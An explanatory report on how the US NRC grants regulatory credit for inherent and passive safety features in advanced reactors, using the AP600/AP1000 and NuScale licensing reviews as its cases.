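# Regulatory credit for inherent safety features in advanced reactor licensing

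## What inherent safety is and what a nuclear regulator can give for it

A nuclear plant has to protect the public even when something in it breaks. Most plants running today do this with pumps, diesel generators and trained operators. Since the 1980s, designers have also proposed reactors that rely more on physical laws and on small amounts of radioactive material, and they have asked for regulatory credit for these features. A regulator gives credit when it reduces, replaces or waives a requirement because it accepts that a design feature provides the same protection. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian reactors, makes this decision. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI similarly gives developers lighter duties for a model they can show to be as safe as one already assessed.

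### Inherent, passive and active safety

Vendors used terms like "inherent safety" loosely for years, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) tried to settle their meaning. Its *Safety related terms for advanced nuclear plants* (1991) uses "inherent safety" to mean that the designer has eliminated one specified hazard through the choice of material or basic concept. A plant with nothing combustible in it is inherently safe against fire, whatever else goes wrong. The coolant in Hermes, a test reactor that Kairos Power is building in Tennessee, is a reactor example. Water in a power reactor stays liquid only under high pressure, which can drive radioactive material out through a break. Hermes lacks that driving force because it uses a molten salt that is liquid near atmospheric pressure.

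Engineers also apply the term to a property of the materials or physics that nobody can switch off. The usual example is a negative temperature coefficient. As the fuel heats up, it captures more neutrons without splitting, which slows the chain reaction. The NRC's *Policy Statement on the Regulation of Advanced Reactors* (2008) includes this among the "inherent or passive means" that it encourages.

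A passive system works by natural forces such as gravity or convection, without outside power or operator action. One design puts a heat exchanger in a pool of water above the core. Hot coolant rises into the exchanger, loses heat to the pool and sinks back down. An active system needs power, moving machinery or a command. The emergency core cooling system in a typical large plant is active. Instruments detect falling pressure, and pumps backed by diesel generators force water into the reactor.

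The boundary between passive and active systems is blurred, so the IAEA defined four categories of passivity. Category A covers components with no moving parts or moving fluids, such as the metal cladding around the fuel. In category B only a fluid moves, as in a pool-cooled heat exchanger. Category C also allows moving parts that need no external signal or power, such as a check valve that opens under pressure alone. Category D allows a signal and a battery to start the process, as when fail-safe logic releases control rods and gravity pulls them in.

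Any of these can fail. A pipe can crack, a valve can stick, and a person can interfere on purpose. The experts who drafted the IAEA's terms argued over check valves in particular, because some doubted that the valves were reliable enough to be called "passive". They settled on a definition based on how a device works and treated reliability separately. Natural forces are also weak. A pump can push water past a partial blockage, while a loop driven by the difference in density between hot and cold water may slow down. Active systems also allow finer control, which the IAEA thought operators might want during an accident.

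The IAEA advised against calling any whole reactor "inherently safe". A reactor would qualify only if its designer eliminated the fission products and their heat, the potential for power surges, and the energy in high temperatures, high pressures and chemical reactions, which the IAEA thought impossible at practical power levels. Removing one hazard can also introduce another. Liquid sodium, like molten salt, doesn't need high pressure, but it burns in air. The IAEA also used a "sanity test" to reject any definition under which Three Mile Island or Chernobyl would have counted as inherently safe before its accident.

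### Three tasks, and the heat that remains

Reactor safety depends on controlling the chain reaction, removing the heat, and containing the radioactive material. Kadak (2008), in *Operational Reactor Safety*, an MIT lecture, treats these as the critical safety functions. Stopping the chain reaction normally takes seconds, as control rods enter the core and absorb neutrons. Removing the heat takes much longer, because fission leaves unstable atoms that keep decaying and producing heat after the chain reaction stops. *Modeling Decay Heat with a Simplified Depletion Chain in OpenMC* (2026) puts this decay heat at 6 to 7% of a reactor's power, or 180 to 210 megawatts (MW) in a reactor that produces 3,000 MW of heat. At Fukushima in 2011, the chain reactions stopped as intended, but the cooling then failed and decay heat melted the fuel.

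A standard approximation, usually credited to the physicists Katharine Way and Eugene Wigner, gives the decay heat at later times. With the constant from BYU's *Nuclear Safety*, lecture notes from Brigham Young University, it is:

P / P₀ = 0.066 × [ t^(−0.2) − (t + T)^(−0.2) ]

Here P is the decay heat, P₀ the power before shutdown, t the time since shutdown and T the time for which the reactor had been running, both in seconds. For a reactor that ran steadily for a year (T = 31,536,000) and shut down one day ago (t = 86,400), t^(−0.2) is 0.1030 and (t + T)^(−0.2) is 0.0316. The difference is 0.0713, and 0.066 times that is 0.0047, so the reactor still gives off about 0.47% of its former power. The table applies the same calculation to a large water-cooled reactor, to the 160 MW module that the company NuScale first designed, and to Hermes.

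| Reactor | Thermal power | Heat after one hour | After one day | After one week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large water-cooled reactor | 3,400 MW | 37 MW | 16 MW | 8.6 MW |
| NuScale module | 160 MW | 1.7 MW | 0.75 MW | 0.40 MW |
| Hermes | 35 MW | 0.38 MW | 0.16 MW | 0.09 MW |

These figures are rough. Argonne National Laboratory's *Thermal Decay Heat* reports that formulas of this kind predict too much heat, though within a factor of two of measured values. Argonne's staff also looked for the formula in the papers usually cited for it and could not find it. *Beta-decay studies for applied and basic nuclear physics* (2020) says that Way and Wigner's method gives a good estimate but is not precise enough for current safety standards, and that analysts now mostly add up the contributions of individual fission products. The comparison between the three reactors still holds, since the formula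 gives them all the same fraction.

Boiling away a kilogram of water at atmospheric pressure takes about 2.26 megajoules, so 16 MW boils off roughly 7 kilograms a second, or some 600 tonnes a day at that rate. Someone has to keep supplying that water or remove the heat another way, which in most large plants requires pumps and a source of power. The NuScale module's heat would boil off about 29 tonnes a day, which a big pool can supply for a long time without anyone intervening. Hermes would boil off about 6 tonnes a day. Geometry also helps small reactors, because a core produces heat throughout its volume and loses it through its surface. Doubling every dimension gives eight times the heat but only four times the surface area.

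But looking at one module can understate the heat from a whole plant. NuScale planned plants with up to twelve modules in a shared pool. If all twelve shut down together, they would still give off 9 MW a day later, more than half the large reactor's figure.

### How the NRC judges a design

A small core also makes radioactive material easier to contain, because there is less of it. Analysts use the source term, which is the amount, kind and timing of the radioactive material released in an accident, to calculate the dose to people nearby. The NRC expresses this dose in rem (1 rem is 10 millisieverts).

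In a traditional safety analysis, the applicant must show that the plant can withstand each of a chosen set of design basis accidents using only safety-related equipment, meaning equipment that meets the NRC's strictest quality rules. BYU's notes list loss of coolant, loss of flow and excess power as the most common design basis accidents, and a total loss of AC power, as at Fukushima, as beyond the design basis. Safety-related equipment is expensive to buy, test and maintain, so vendors have good reason to want less of it.

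Defence in depth means having several independent layers of protection, so that no single failure or mistaken analysis leads to harm. The NRC describes a probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) as a model of what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences would be. In much of the argument over credit, a vendor uses a PRA to argue that some layer of protection adds almost nothing to safety, and defenders of the layer answer that a PRA covers only the accidents its makers thought of.

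The NRC's staff do the main review, in which they question the applicant and write a safety evaluation. The Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards (ACRS), a panel of independent experts that Congress established in the Atomic Energy Act, then gives its own view of the hazards. The Commission is above both, and it sets policy and has the final authority. It regained its full five members in December 2025, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC updates* (2026), and President Trump then made Ho Nieh its chair.

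*NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (Newsroom America, 2026) carries the NRC's 12 November announcement of a rule that narrows the committee's role. The rule focuses ACRS reviews on safety-significant issues, including "truly novel or noteworthy" technologies. It takes effect 75 days after publication unless significant adverse comments arrive by 17 December, when the comment period closes (Gayed, 2026, *The NRC Just Cut Its Reactor Review Board Down to Statutory Minimums*). As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force and cannot take effect before late January.

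Applicants have several routes to a reactor:

- Under Part 50 of the NRC's regulations, a company first obtains a construction permit and later an operating licence.
- Under Part 52, a combined licence covers both steps, with conditions.
- A vendor with no site can seek a design certification, in which the NRC approves the design by making a rule. Later applicants can then refer to it.
- A standard design approval comes from the staff without a rulemaking, and carries less legal weight.

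Vendors can also submit topical reports, each on a single method or component, which the staff approve once for repeated use. If a rule does not suit a design, the applicant can request an exemption.

### What credit can consist of

The requirements below come from experience with large water-cooled plants. Each could in principle shrink for a design that removes the reason for it.

| Form of credit | What a large plant usually has | What might justify less |
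|---|---|---|
| Fewer safety-related systems | Pumps, diesel generators and cooling-water systems in the top quality class | Cooling that works without power |
| No pressure-tight containment | A strong, sealed building around the reactor | Barriers, often in the fuel itself, that hold the material (functional containment) |
| Smaller emergency planning zone | Advance plans for sheltering and evacuation out to about 10 miles | A small or slow release |
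| Fewer operators | A fixed minimum of licensed staff | A long period in which nobody needs to act |
| Lighter security | Armed guards and physical barriers | Little that a saboteur could break to cause a release |
| Easier siting | Distance from towns and cities | A low dose at the site boundary |
| Shorter review | Years of questions and answers | Fewer systems to examine |

Each entry in the right-hand column is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. Proof that a cooling loop runs without power supports removing the diesel generators, but it does little to show that the fuel will retain its fission products or that the reactor needs fewer guards.

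A shorter review is also a different kind of benefit from the others. It gets the same plant licensed sooner, whereas relief from a requirement changes the finished plant, which might have fewer diesel generators or a smaller evacuation zone. Simple designs may well be reviewed faster, since there is less to review, but so can any design when the agency changes its procedures.

Many of the NRC's changes in 2026 are procedural. They follow the ADVANCE Act of 2024 and Executive Order 14300 of May 2025, both of which press the agency to license reactors faster. The NRC's *Increased Flexibility in the Mandatory Hearing Process* (2026), in effect since 15 May, loosened how the agency holds legally required hearings. A quicker hearing helps a plant that relies on pumps for cooling as much as one that cools itself. An October rule lets applicants rely on earlier reactor authorizations by the Department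 of Energy or the Department of War. The NRC describes it as an additional means of demonstrating a reactor's safety functions, so applicants must still demonstrate those functions. Nuclear Engineering International reports that officials expect Part 53, a new licensing route, to cut reviews to 18 months or less and perhaps halve the cost of an application.

Other proposals go further and would change the requirements. In July 2026 the NRC proposed what it called its most comprehensive update to power plant licensing in decades. The document is 553 pages long, according to *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* (Patel, 2026). A separate rule for microreactors and reactors of comparable risk was still a proposal in early December. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026), which tracks these rules, lists 26 January 2027 as the date for the final version.

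Seeking relief can slow a review, because an applicant has to argue for each piece of relief and the staff need time to check the argument. The new ACRS rule has a similar side effect because it keeps the committee focused on first-of-a-kind designs. A reactor that achieves safety in a new way may therefore go through a step that a more familiar one skips.

### What the NRC expects of advanced reactors

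The NRC first published its policy on advanced reactors in July 1986, partly to tell designers early what it would like to see. It amended the policy in 1994 to deal with metric units and revised it in 2008 to cover security, emergency preparedness, theft and international safeguards. A later NRC report defined an advanced reactor as a commercial design, water-cooled or not, that incorporates the expectations in the 2008 statement.

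The NRC's policy requires advanced reactors to give at least the same protection as the water-cooled plants that the agency licensed before 1997. The Commission also "expects" larger safety margins, or simplified, inherent, passive or other innovative means of achieving safety, but does not require them. NC WARN, an environmental group in North Carolina, commented on the draft that it was untenable to call for safer new reactors while leaving existing and proposed ones alone. The NRC replied that the policy did not require advanced designs to be safer, only to provide the same degree of protection. The Union of Concerned Scientists wanted the expectations turned into general design criteria, which are binding, but the agency refused because it did not intend to raise the minimum.

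The statement then lists fourteen attributes for designers to consider. They include simpler and highly reliable systems for shutdown and decay heat removal, more time before anything challenges the safety systems, less need for operator action, and multiple barriers against a release. The policy requires none of them, although a few repeat requirements found elsewhere.

The Commission's 2008 policy statement makes no firm promise about what a designer gets for including these attributes. Reviews might be faster, since including the attributes "may promote more efficient and effective design reviews". Requirements might also be fewer or less strict, since their number and nature "may depend" on how far a design includes the attributes. But listing an attribute "does not necessarily mean" that specific licensing criteria will attach to it. The Commission also expected emergency planning to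 complement the new safety features, and did not suggest that the features might replace it.

This caution is defensible because the NRC had found that even variations on established designs could raise technical problems, and it could hardly decide how much credit to give features it had not seen. But it means vendors must spend heavily on a design before knowing how much credit it will receive. The NRC's remedy was to invite vendors to present their concepts early. It would comment on them and could develop preliminary licensing criteria.

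The statement is much firmer about proof. It makes applicants responsible for the research behind their designs, including tests of any new feature that uses simplified, inherent or passive means. The tests must show that the feature performs as predicted and interacts acceptably with other systems, and they must produce enough data to validate the computer codes that model it. Validation is demanding for passive cooling because the forces that drive the flow are small, and a modest error in calculating them can change whether the core is predicted to stay covered with water.

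## AP600 and AP1000: passive cooling accepted, with conditions on the backup systems

The AP600, a water-cooled plant designed to generate about 600 MW of electricity, was the first passive power reactor that the NRC certified. Its vendor, Westinghouse, applied for certification in June 1992 and received it in December 1999, but no utility built one. Westinghouse then enlarged the design into the AP1000 and applied for certification of the new design in March 2002. The NRC certified it in January 2006, and two AP1000s now run at the Vogtle plant in Georgia.

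Neither design is small, with the AP600 producing 1,933 MW of heat and the AP1000 3,400 MW, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Comparison of selected AP1000 parameters*. The AP1000 therefore has as much decay heat to remove as the large water-cooled reactor in the earlier table, so Westinghouse had to earn credit through the way the plant removes that heat.

### A leak, step by step

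The AP1000 still has pumps and diesel generators, and operators would normally use them first if something went wrong. But Westinghouse claimed almost no credit for them in its analysis of design basis accidents, so it didn't have to build them to safety-related standards. The safety-related cooling systems contain no pumps. Their valves run on batteries, on compressed air or on the pressure of the water itself. (NuScale later did without safety-related electrical power altogether.)

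Suppose a two-inch hole opens in a cold leg, one of the pipes that return cooled water to the reactor. The NRC's *APEX-AP1000 Confirmatory Testing To Support AP1000 Design Certification* (2005) divides an accident of this kind into five phases:

1. **High-pressure blowdown.** Water escapes and the pressure falls from its normal level of about 155 atmospheres. Control rods drop into the core and the main coolant pumps stop. Valves open below two core makeup tanks, which sit above the reactor and hold cold water. A pipe from the cold leg keeps the top of each tank at reactor pressure, so the water can run down under its own weight.
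2. **Natural circulation.** Hot water rises into a heat exchanger inside a very large storage tank, gives up its heat and sinks back to the reactor.
3. **Depressurization.** As the makeup tanks drain, their falling level triggers four stages of valves that let steam out on purpose. Two more tanks, which hold water under compressed gas, empty into the reactor as its pressure drops. In the fourth stage, explosive charges open wide vents from the reactor's hot pipes straight into the containment building.
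4. **Gravity injection.** Once the reactor is close to the pressure of the building around it, water from the storage tank flows in through check valves.
5. **Recirculation.** By now the spilled water has flooded the bottom of the building, and it flows back into the reactor. Steam from the core condenses on the steel containment wall and runs down again. Air and a film of water on the outside of the wall carry the heat away.

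A tank of water can't drain into a vessel at high pressure, so the plant has to depressurize the vessel first, even though this turns a small leak into a large one.

### Why weak forces worried the NRC

A column of water ten metres high exerts about 98 kilopascals (kPa), or roughly one atmosphere. During gravity injection, the flow varies approximately as

flow ∝ √(ρgh − Δp)

where ρ is the density of the water, g the acceleration due to gravity, h the height of the water above the reactor inlet, and Δp the amount by which the pressure in the reactor exceeds the pressure in the building. Take h as ten metres and suppose a computer code predicts a Δp of 60 kPa, which leaves 38 kPa to drive the flow. If the true figure is 80 kPa, only 18 kPa remains and the flow is 31% lower than predicted. A pump with 1,000 kPa to spare would lose about 1% from the same error.

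Several ordinary mistakes can produce an error of that size. A wrong estimate of heat transfer leads to the wrong calculated amount of steam, and so the wrong Δp. A metre of trapped gas in a ten-metre downward pipe removes a tenth of the driving pressure. Extra friction in the pipes also cuts the flow.

James Taylor, then the NRC's executive director for operations, raised a more concrete concern with the Commission in *Policy and Technical Issues Associated with the Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems* (1994), better known as SECY-94-084. He pointed out that a pump can force open a stuck check valve, while gravity may not. He also cited an IAEA finding that check valves fail about as often as active components, which fail 3 to 30 times per million hours, compared with 1 to 10 times per billion hours for passive components.

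In existing plants, the staff treated most check valves as passive and did not assume that one would fail during an accident. Taylor proposed a stricter rule for passive plants, which depended on gravity. Designers would have to assume that a check valve would fail unless data showed a failure probability of about 1 in 10,000 per year or less.

Reliability was also hard to quantify. Engineers can count how often pumps fail to start, but they have no similar data on how often a cooling loop's flow is too weak even though every part works. Taylor (1995), in *Key Technical Issues Pertaining to the Westinghouse AP600 Standardized Passive Reactor Design*, reported that calculating this kind of reliability would take a "prohibitively large number of computations". Westinghouse proposed to analyse the riskiest accident sequences with pessimistic inputs and show that the core stayed well clear of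 damage. The staff agreed in principle, while the ACRS thought this shortcut "may be expedient" but wanted work on the probabilities to continue. The shortcut's validity depends on the choice of inputs and the computer code, which made the tests important.

### What the tests found

Passive systems affect one another, so testing each component alone was not enough. Westinghouse and the NRC also ran integral tests, which simulated accidents in a scale model of the whole cooling system, with electric heaters in place of fuel. Engineers use such tests to check whether a computer code predicts the model's behaviour, and then rely on the code for the full plant, because a scale model can't prove that the plant works.

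Westinghouse simulated thirteen design basis events at SPES-2 in Italy, which had the AP600's full height and pressure but 1/395 of its volume. The APEX facility at Oregon State University had a quarter of the height and ran at reduced pressure, which made it suitable for simulating the long, low-pressure end of an accident. The NRC sponsored its own tests at APEX and at the ROSA facility in Japan, and it used about 75 APEX tests when it certified the AP600.

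The NRC had to reconsider the evidence for passive cooling because the AP1000 produces 76% more heat than the AP600 in a reactor vessel of the same diameter. More steam flows upwards, at higher speed, and can carry water out of the vessel through the fourth-stage vents. This carryover also slows the fall in pressure, so gravity injection starts later. Before Westinghouse applied, the NRC accepted most of the AP600 evidence for the new design, but not the evidence on carryover. It also found that one of Westinghouse's computer codes lacked an acceptable carryover model.

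Oregon State rebuilt its APEX test facility in 2002 with more heating power, larger makeup tanks and 76% more flow area in the fourth-stage vents. *AP1000 Design Basis Event Simulation at the APEX-1000 Test Facility* reports that the core stayed covered with ample margin in simulated pipe breaks. From June 2003 to July 2004, the NRC ran eight harsher tests in which two or more passive components failed together. These tests confirmed that a lot of water leaves through the vents. When two of the four fourth-stage valves failed on the side of the plant away from the pressurizer (the vessel that controls the system's pressure), the water level dropped below the top of the core. The simulated fuel began to overheat in two of the eight tests.

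These accidents were beyond the design basis, which assumes only one such failure, but they showed how few failures could uncover the core and which failures mattered most.

Westinghouse also changed some hardware, fitting the makeup tanks with check valves that are normally open, so a weak flow doesn't have to push them open. In *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems*, its review of the AP1000, the NRC staff concluded that tests and analysis had "reduced, but not eliminated" the uncertainties.

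### Regulating equipment that is not safety-related

The NRC addressed the remaining doubt by regulating the backup systems. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the utilities' research body, worked out the method with the NRC staff in 1993, and Taylor presented it to the Commission in SECY-94-084. Hoyle (1994) recorded in a memorandum that every Commissioner approved it. The staff revised the paper in 1995 as SECY-95-132 and left this part unchanged.

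The designer first builds a normal PRA that includes all the plant's equipment, then a "focused" PRA in which every backup that is not safety-related fails when needed. Both use the same frequencies for the events that start accidents. In the focused PRA, the passive systems alone must keep core damage below once in 10,000 years of reactor operation and a large release below once in a million years. If they miss either goal, the designer adds backups to the model until the results meet both, and the NRC regulates each backup added.

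A backup system can also come under regulation if the plant needs it to comply with a specific rule, to stay safe after an earthquake or beyond 72 hours, to protect the containment, or to stop one system from interfering with another.

In the risk study, the AP1000 missed the large-release goal when all its backup systems were assumed to fail. It met both goals once Westinghouse took credit for a set of manual controls that can start the passive systems if the main protection system doesn't. The shortfall therefore came more from the risk that the passive systems wouldn't start than from the risk of weak flow. The NRC put these controls in the plant's technical specifications, which are binding operating limits that can force a shutdown.

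Another fourteen backup functions received milder "availability controls". These require the owner to keep specified equipment working, test it at set intervals and repair it by set deadlines. The owner doesn't have to shut the reactor down after missing a repair deadline, but the controls are compulsory because the NRC wrote them into the rule that certifies the AP1000. They cover the ordinary cooling pumps and their power supply, partly as a margin in case the gravity-injection valves or long-term cooling perform worse than predicted.

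### What happens after 72 hours

EPRI wanted passive plants to remain safe for 72 hours without operator action or outside help. The limit reflects how much water a plant can store, and someone has to refill the tanks once the 72 hours are over. The decay heat of a reactor the size of the AP1000 could boil away about 1,850 tonnes of water in that time, according to the formula in the previous section.

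Westinghouse proposed that AP600 owners bring in portable pumps, generators and supplies from elsewhere. Taylor (1996), in *Policy and Key Technical Issues Pertaining to the Westinghouse AP600*, advised against giving credit for this. Hurricane Andrew had left the Turkey Point plant in Florida without reliable grid power for six and a half days, and fuel trucks couldn't reach the site for the first two days. Taylor also thought that towns in the middle of a disaster should not also have to provide for a reactor's safety.

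The Commission agreed in January 1997 that a plant must have the equipment on site, with enough fuel and other supplies for seven days. The AP1000 therefore has small extra diesel generators, a pump and water tank to refill its cooling supply, and fans for the control room. This equipment does not have to start automatically, but it must survive earthquakes and storms.

### What Westinghouse gained and what it still had to provide

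| Usual requirement | What the NRC accepted | What it wanted in return |
|---|---|---|
| Safety-related cooling pumps | Pumps outside the safety-related class | Availability controls on injection and shutdown cooling |
| Safety-related diesel generators | Generators outside the safety-related class | Availability controls, and small protected generators for use after 72 hours |
| Two connections to the grid | A partial exemption | Availability controls on grid power during some shutdown work |
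| Safety-related equipment that can cool the reactor to 93°C within 36 hours | Passive cooling to 216°C | Reliable active equipment to finish the cooldown |

The change in shutdown temperature is an example of regulatory credit based on physics. The passive heat exchanger sits in a pool that boils, so it can't cool the reactor below the boiling point of water. The older rule required a cold reactor mainly so that people could inspect and repair it. Taylor accepted that a hotter reactor was also safe if the chain reaction had stopped, the heat could be removed and the radioactive material stayed contained.

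The staff gave the AP600's natural processes less credit for containing radioactive material. Existing plants had a safety-related spray to wash radioactive particles out of the containment air, while Westinghouse relied on the particles settling on their own. In 1996 the staff thought relying on settling was too uncertain for a severe accident. Westinghouse proposed using the plant's ordinary fan coolers, but the staff knew of no experimental data on how well they removed particles, and a new test programme would have delayed certification. Both certified designs include a spray fed from the fire-protection system, which is not safety-related.

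Westinghouse thought the NRC was asking for too much. In *Westinghouse Comments on SECY-94-084*, Liparulo (1994) complained that the method let the staff add oversight at the end without saying what would trigger it. He also objected that some testing and reliability requirements applied to backups before the risk study had shown they were needed. He argued that extra test connections on the check valves could malfunction and make the system less reliable. The Commission told the staff to accommodate his comments on the method itself. By 1996 Westinghouse was arguing that the passive systems could handle every important accident alone, so the active backups needed no oversight.

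The objection about test connections is fair, since every added valve can leak or stick. The claim that the backups needed no oversight is weaker, because it relied on the same calculations of weak flows that the NRC doubted, and in the later AP1000 study the design missed a safety goal without help from equipment outside the safety-related class. The NRC's terms were also fairly mild. An owner still has to buy and maintain pumps and diesel generators, but it can buy them to a lower standard and keep the plant running when one is out of service for too long.

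Despite its passive cooling, the AP600 took seven and a half years to certify, while the AP1000 took less than four. Both designs rely on gravity in the same way, so the AP1000's review was probably shorter mainly because methods and test data already existed from the AP600. The NRC's *Regulatory Treatment of Non-Safety Systems for Passive Advanced Light Water Reactors* (2014) later turned the agency's approach to backup systems into general guidance for passive water-cooled plants.

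## NuScale's design review: fewer safety systems and a long review

NuScale went further than Westinghouse by designing a plant that needs no safety-related electricity. The reactor grew out of work at Oregon State University, where the APEX tests were run. It was the first small modular reactor the NRC reviewed. NuScale applied for certification on December 31, 2016. The NRC staff finished their technical review in August 2020, and the certification took effect in February 2023.

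### How a module cools itself

The NRC's *NuScale Small Modular Reactor Design Certification* (2023) covers a plant with up to twelve modules, each producing 160 MW of heat and 50 MW of electricity. The core, steam generators and pressurizer share one vessel. A steel containment vessel fits closely around it, and the whole module sits partly submerged in a pool below ground level. The reactor has no coolant pumps, even for normal operation. Hot water rises from the core through a central riser, transfers heat to the steam generators and sinks back through the downcomer, the gap around the riser.

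Because the steam generators sit inside the vessel, no large pipes connect them to the core. The design therefore eliminates the hazard of a large pipe break, which makes it inherently safe against that one accident in the IAEA's sense. The cooling after a shutdown is only passive, so it can still fail. If the plant loses power, it works like this:

1. The control rods drop into the core and stop the chain reaction.
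2. Steam from the steam generators flows to condensers in the pool, turns back to water and returns by gravity.
3. Five emergency cooling valves open on a signal or when they lose power. Three of them vent steam from the reactor into the containment vessel, where it condenses on the cold steel wall and collects at the bottom. The other two let this water flow back to the core.

One valve of each kind is enough. Nobody has to pump in more water, because the coolant stays inside the containment vessel.

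### No safety-related electricity

The NRC's General Design Criteria set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants. Criterion 17 requires on-site and off-site power for equipment important to safety, and criterion 18 requires owners to be able to inspect and test those power systems. NuScale requested exemptions from both, and from the electrical parts of six other criteria. It argued that a power failure could not disable the safety systems, since they go to their safe positions without power. The staff agreed on conditions for this argument in a topical report, then checked that the design met them. The ACRS noted in its *Report on the Safety Aspects of the NuScale Small Modular Reactor* (2020) that the plant would be the first licensed without safety-related power.

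The exemption made the five valves much more important. A valve that opens whenever the power fails might also open by mistake at full pressure and cause a leak. NuScale therefore fitted a smaller "block" valve that keeps the main valve shut until the reactor's pressure falls.

This device led to a dispute over the single failure criterion, under which a safety system must still work after any one active component fails. NuScale assumed that a main valve might fail to open, but not that a block valve might fail to close. The staff thought the criterion might require NuScale to assume the block valve's failure too, and asked the Commission to decide in April 2019. According to the NRC's *Transient and Accident Analyses*, a chapter of the 2020 safety evaluation, the Commission told the staff that July to leave out the block valve's failure, citing its safety goals and its policy of using risk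 information. NuScale was therefore excused from an assumption in the safety analysis as well as from an equipment requirement.

### Six operators for twelve reactors

The NRC's staffing rules require a licensed operator at the controls of every fuelled reactor, and their table doesn't cover more than two reactors run from one control room. NuScale proposed six licensed operators for up to twelve modules. The NRC accepted this and wrote a special staffing table into the certification rule, so a future owner won't need an exemption.

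The case for a small crew is that operators would need to do little in an accident. NuScale's PRA identified only two human actions that mattered much to risk, both of which add water. The ACRS found that NuScale had done more work on human factors than certification required. But the staff had not reviewed "errors of commission", in which an operator's action makes things worse. They relied on NuScale's statement that written procedures, a colleague's check and a supervisor would guard against such errors in infrequent operations. The committee wanted the staff to ensure that a future owner's procedures included these safeguards.

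NuScale also obtained relief from a test of leakage from the whole containment. Its containment is a steel pressure vessel that inspectors can examine completely, inside and out. In return, owners must pressure-test the vessel before use, test its penetrations at each refuelling and inspect it throughout its life.

### Criterion 27 and the stuck control rod

Safety analysts assume that the most effective control rod sticks outside the core. In a NuScale module, the chain reaction could then restart a day or two after shutdown, partly because xenon, a fission product that absorbs neutrons, decays away. The passive cooling also makes the water colder and denser, so it slows neutrons better. The negative temperature coefficient that restrains the chain reaction in a hot core therefore promotes it as the core cools. In older plants, emergency pumps inject water containing boron, which absorbs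 neutrons, but NuScale's emergency cooling adds no water and therefore no boron.

General Design Criterion 27 calls for "reliably controlling reactivity changes" after an accident, with a margin for stuck rods, so that operators can still cool the core. In *NuScale Power Exemption Request from 10 CFR Part 50, Appendix A*, Doane (2018), then the NRC's executive director for operations, explained to the Commission why NuScale and the staff disagreed about what this requirement meant.

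NuScale argued that the criterion requires only that the core can be cooled, not that the reactor stay shut down. The Atomic Energy Commission, which regulated reactors before the NRC, had removed draft wording about "making and holding the core subcritical" before it adopted the criterion in 1971. The staff attributed that change more narrowly to Westinghouse's observation that some plants already licensed would briefly return to power after a steam pipe broke, until injected boron shut them down again. The staff also noted that related rules require systems to remove decay heat, but not the heat of a continuing chain reaction. Those rules support the staff's reading, although NuScale's fits the wording of the criterion better.

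NuScale applied for an exemption while maintaining that it didn't need one. The staff set three conditions:

- The fuel must stay within its design limits if the reactor returns to power.
- A return to power must not be expected during a module's lifetime.
- The added risk from a plant with several modules must remain very low.

NuScale estimated the chance of such a restart at less than one in a million per module per year, or less than once in about 83,000 years for twelve modules. The ACRS added that the power would reach at most 2% of normal, or 3.2 MW. This roughly equals the decay heat four minutes after shutdown, by the formula in the first section. The restart would take 24 to 48 hours to develop, so operators would have time to free the rod or add boron.

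The NRC granted the exemption, but the replacement criterion forbids any fuel failure in the accidents it covers. A majority of the ACRS agreed. Some members thought NuScale should have strengthened its safety-related equipment instead, and all of them said the exemption should not become a precedent.

### What the ACRS still wanted to see

In July 2020 the ACRS concluded that NuScale plants could operate without undue risk and recommended approval. It also asked to review three unfinished matters later.

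**Boron dilution** was the most awkward issue for a plant that relies on boiling and condensation. Boron stays behind when water boils, so the condensed steam contains almost none. This diluted water can collect in the downcomer. If it is then pushed into the core, the chain reaction could restart quickly and damage the fuel. NuScale added holes in the riser to mix the water, but once the emergency valves open, the water level falls below the holes. In some accidents, the boron concentration in the downcomer could, within a few hours, drop below the level needed to prevent a restart.

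An operator trying to help might then push the diluted water into the core, and the plant has no instruments to show where the boron is. A plant that stays safe without operator action may therefore still need careful handling during recovery. NuScale left the recovery procedures to the future owner, but the committee thought the procedures needed a stronger technical basis first.

The emergency valves needed changes after demonstration tests, and later tests showed that the changes worked. But boric acid deposits, heat and radiation might cause several valves to fail together after years of service. The committee wanted long-term qualification tests to check the failure rates in the PRA.

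The PRA's calculated risk was very low, but the committee wrote that its results "cannot be validated with confidence at this time". The PRA left out boron dilution, lacked a finished model of the crane that moves the modules, and included only a limited study of how modules might affect one another. In the NRC's *Probabilistic Risk Assessment and Severe Accident Evaluation*, the staff accepted the PRA as suitable for a plant still at the design stage. They judged that cautious assumptions could cover missing details, such as cable routes and operating procedures, and that boron dilution would not damage the core. The committee did not fully agree. Its doubts matter for regulatory credit because the low calculated risk had helped NuScale win relief on the block valves and criterion 27.

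### Three matters left out of the certification

Certification normally settles a design issue for every later applicant. The NRC left three issues open because it lacked the information to settle them:

- **Radiation shielding.** NuScale's dose calculations assumed a solid wall between the modules and a nearby gallery, but large steam, water and ventilation lines pass through it.
- **Gas monitoring after a severe accident.** Equipment that samples the containment for explosive gas might leak outside it. Someone would have to close the valve by hand, and nobody had worked out the radiation dose at that spot.
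- **Steam generator tubes.** Water boiling inside the tubes can surge back and forth in "density wave oscillations", which might damage them. NuScale first stated that its flow restrictors would prevent the oscillations, and later only that they would reduce the potential for them. It had tested the restrictors with forward flow but not with reverse flow.

The steam generators were the most serious of the three, because they also carry heat away after a shutdown. Some ACRS members thought NuScale should have finished this work before receiving any approval.

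NuScale objected to the other two exclusions. In *Lessons-Learned from the Design Certification Review of the NuScale Power, LLC*, a letter to the NRC, the company's vice president for regulatory affairs argued that earlier applicants had left shielding details until later (Bergman, 2021). He also thought the staff were misreading the rules on gas monitoring, and complained that NuScale learned their final position only when they published it. The complaint about late notice is reasonable, but on the shielding, the NRC had identified a specific gap between the drawings and the calculations.

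### An engineer's dissent on earthquakes

The reactor building holds the pool that the cooling system needs. Shortly after the staff approved the design in September 2020, John Ma, a senior structural engineer at the NRC, filed a formal dissent questioning whether the building would survive an earthquake. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *The NRC Must Act to Ensure the NuScale Reactor Building Will Not...* (2022), managers rejected the dissent in April 2021, and Ma appealed. In February 2022 the NRC's executive director found that the staff had not sufficiently documented their reasons for accepting one of NuScale's methods, and ordered them to look again.

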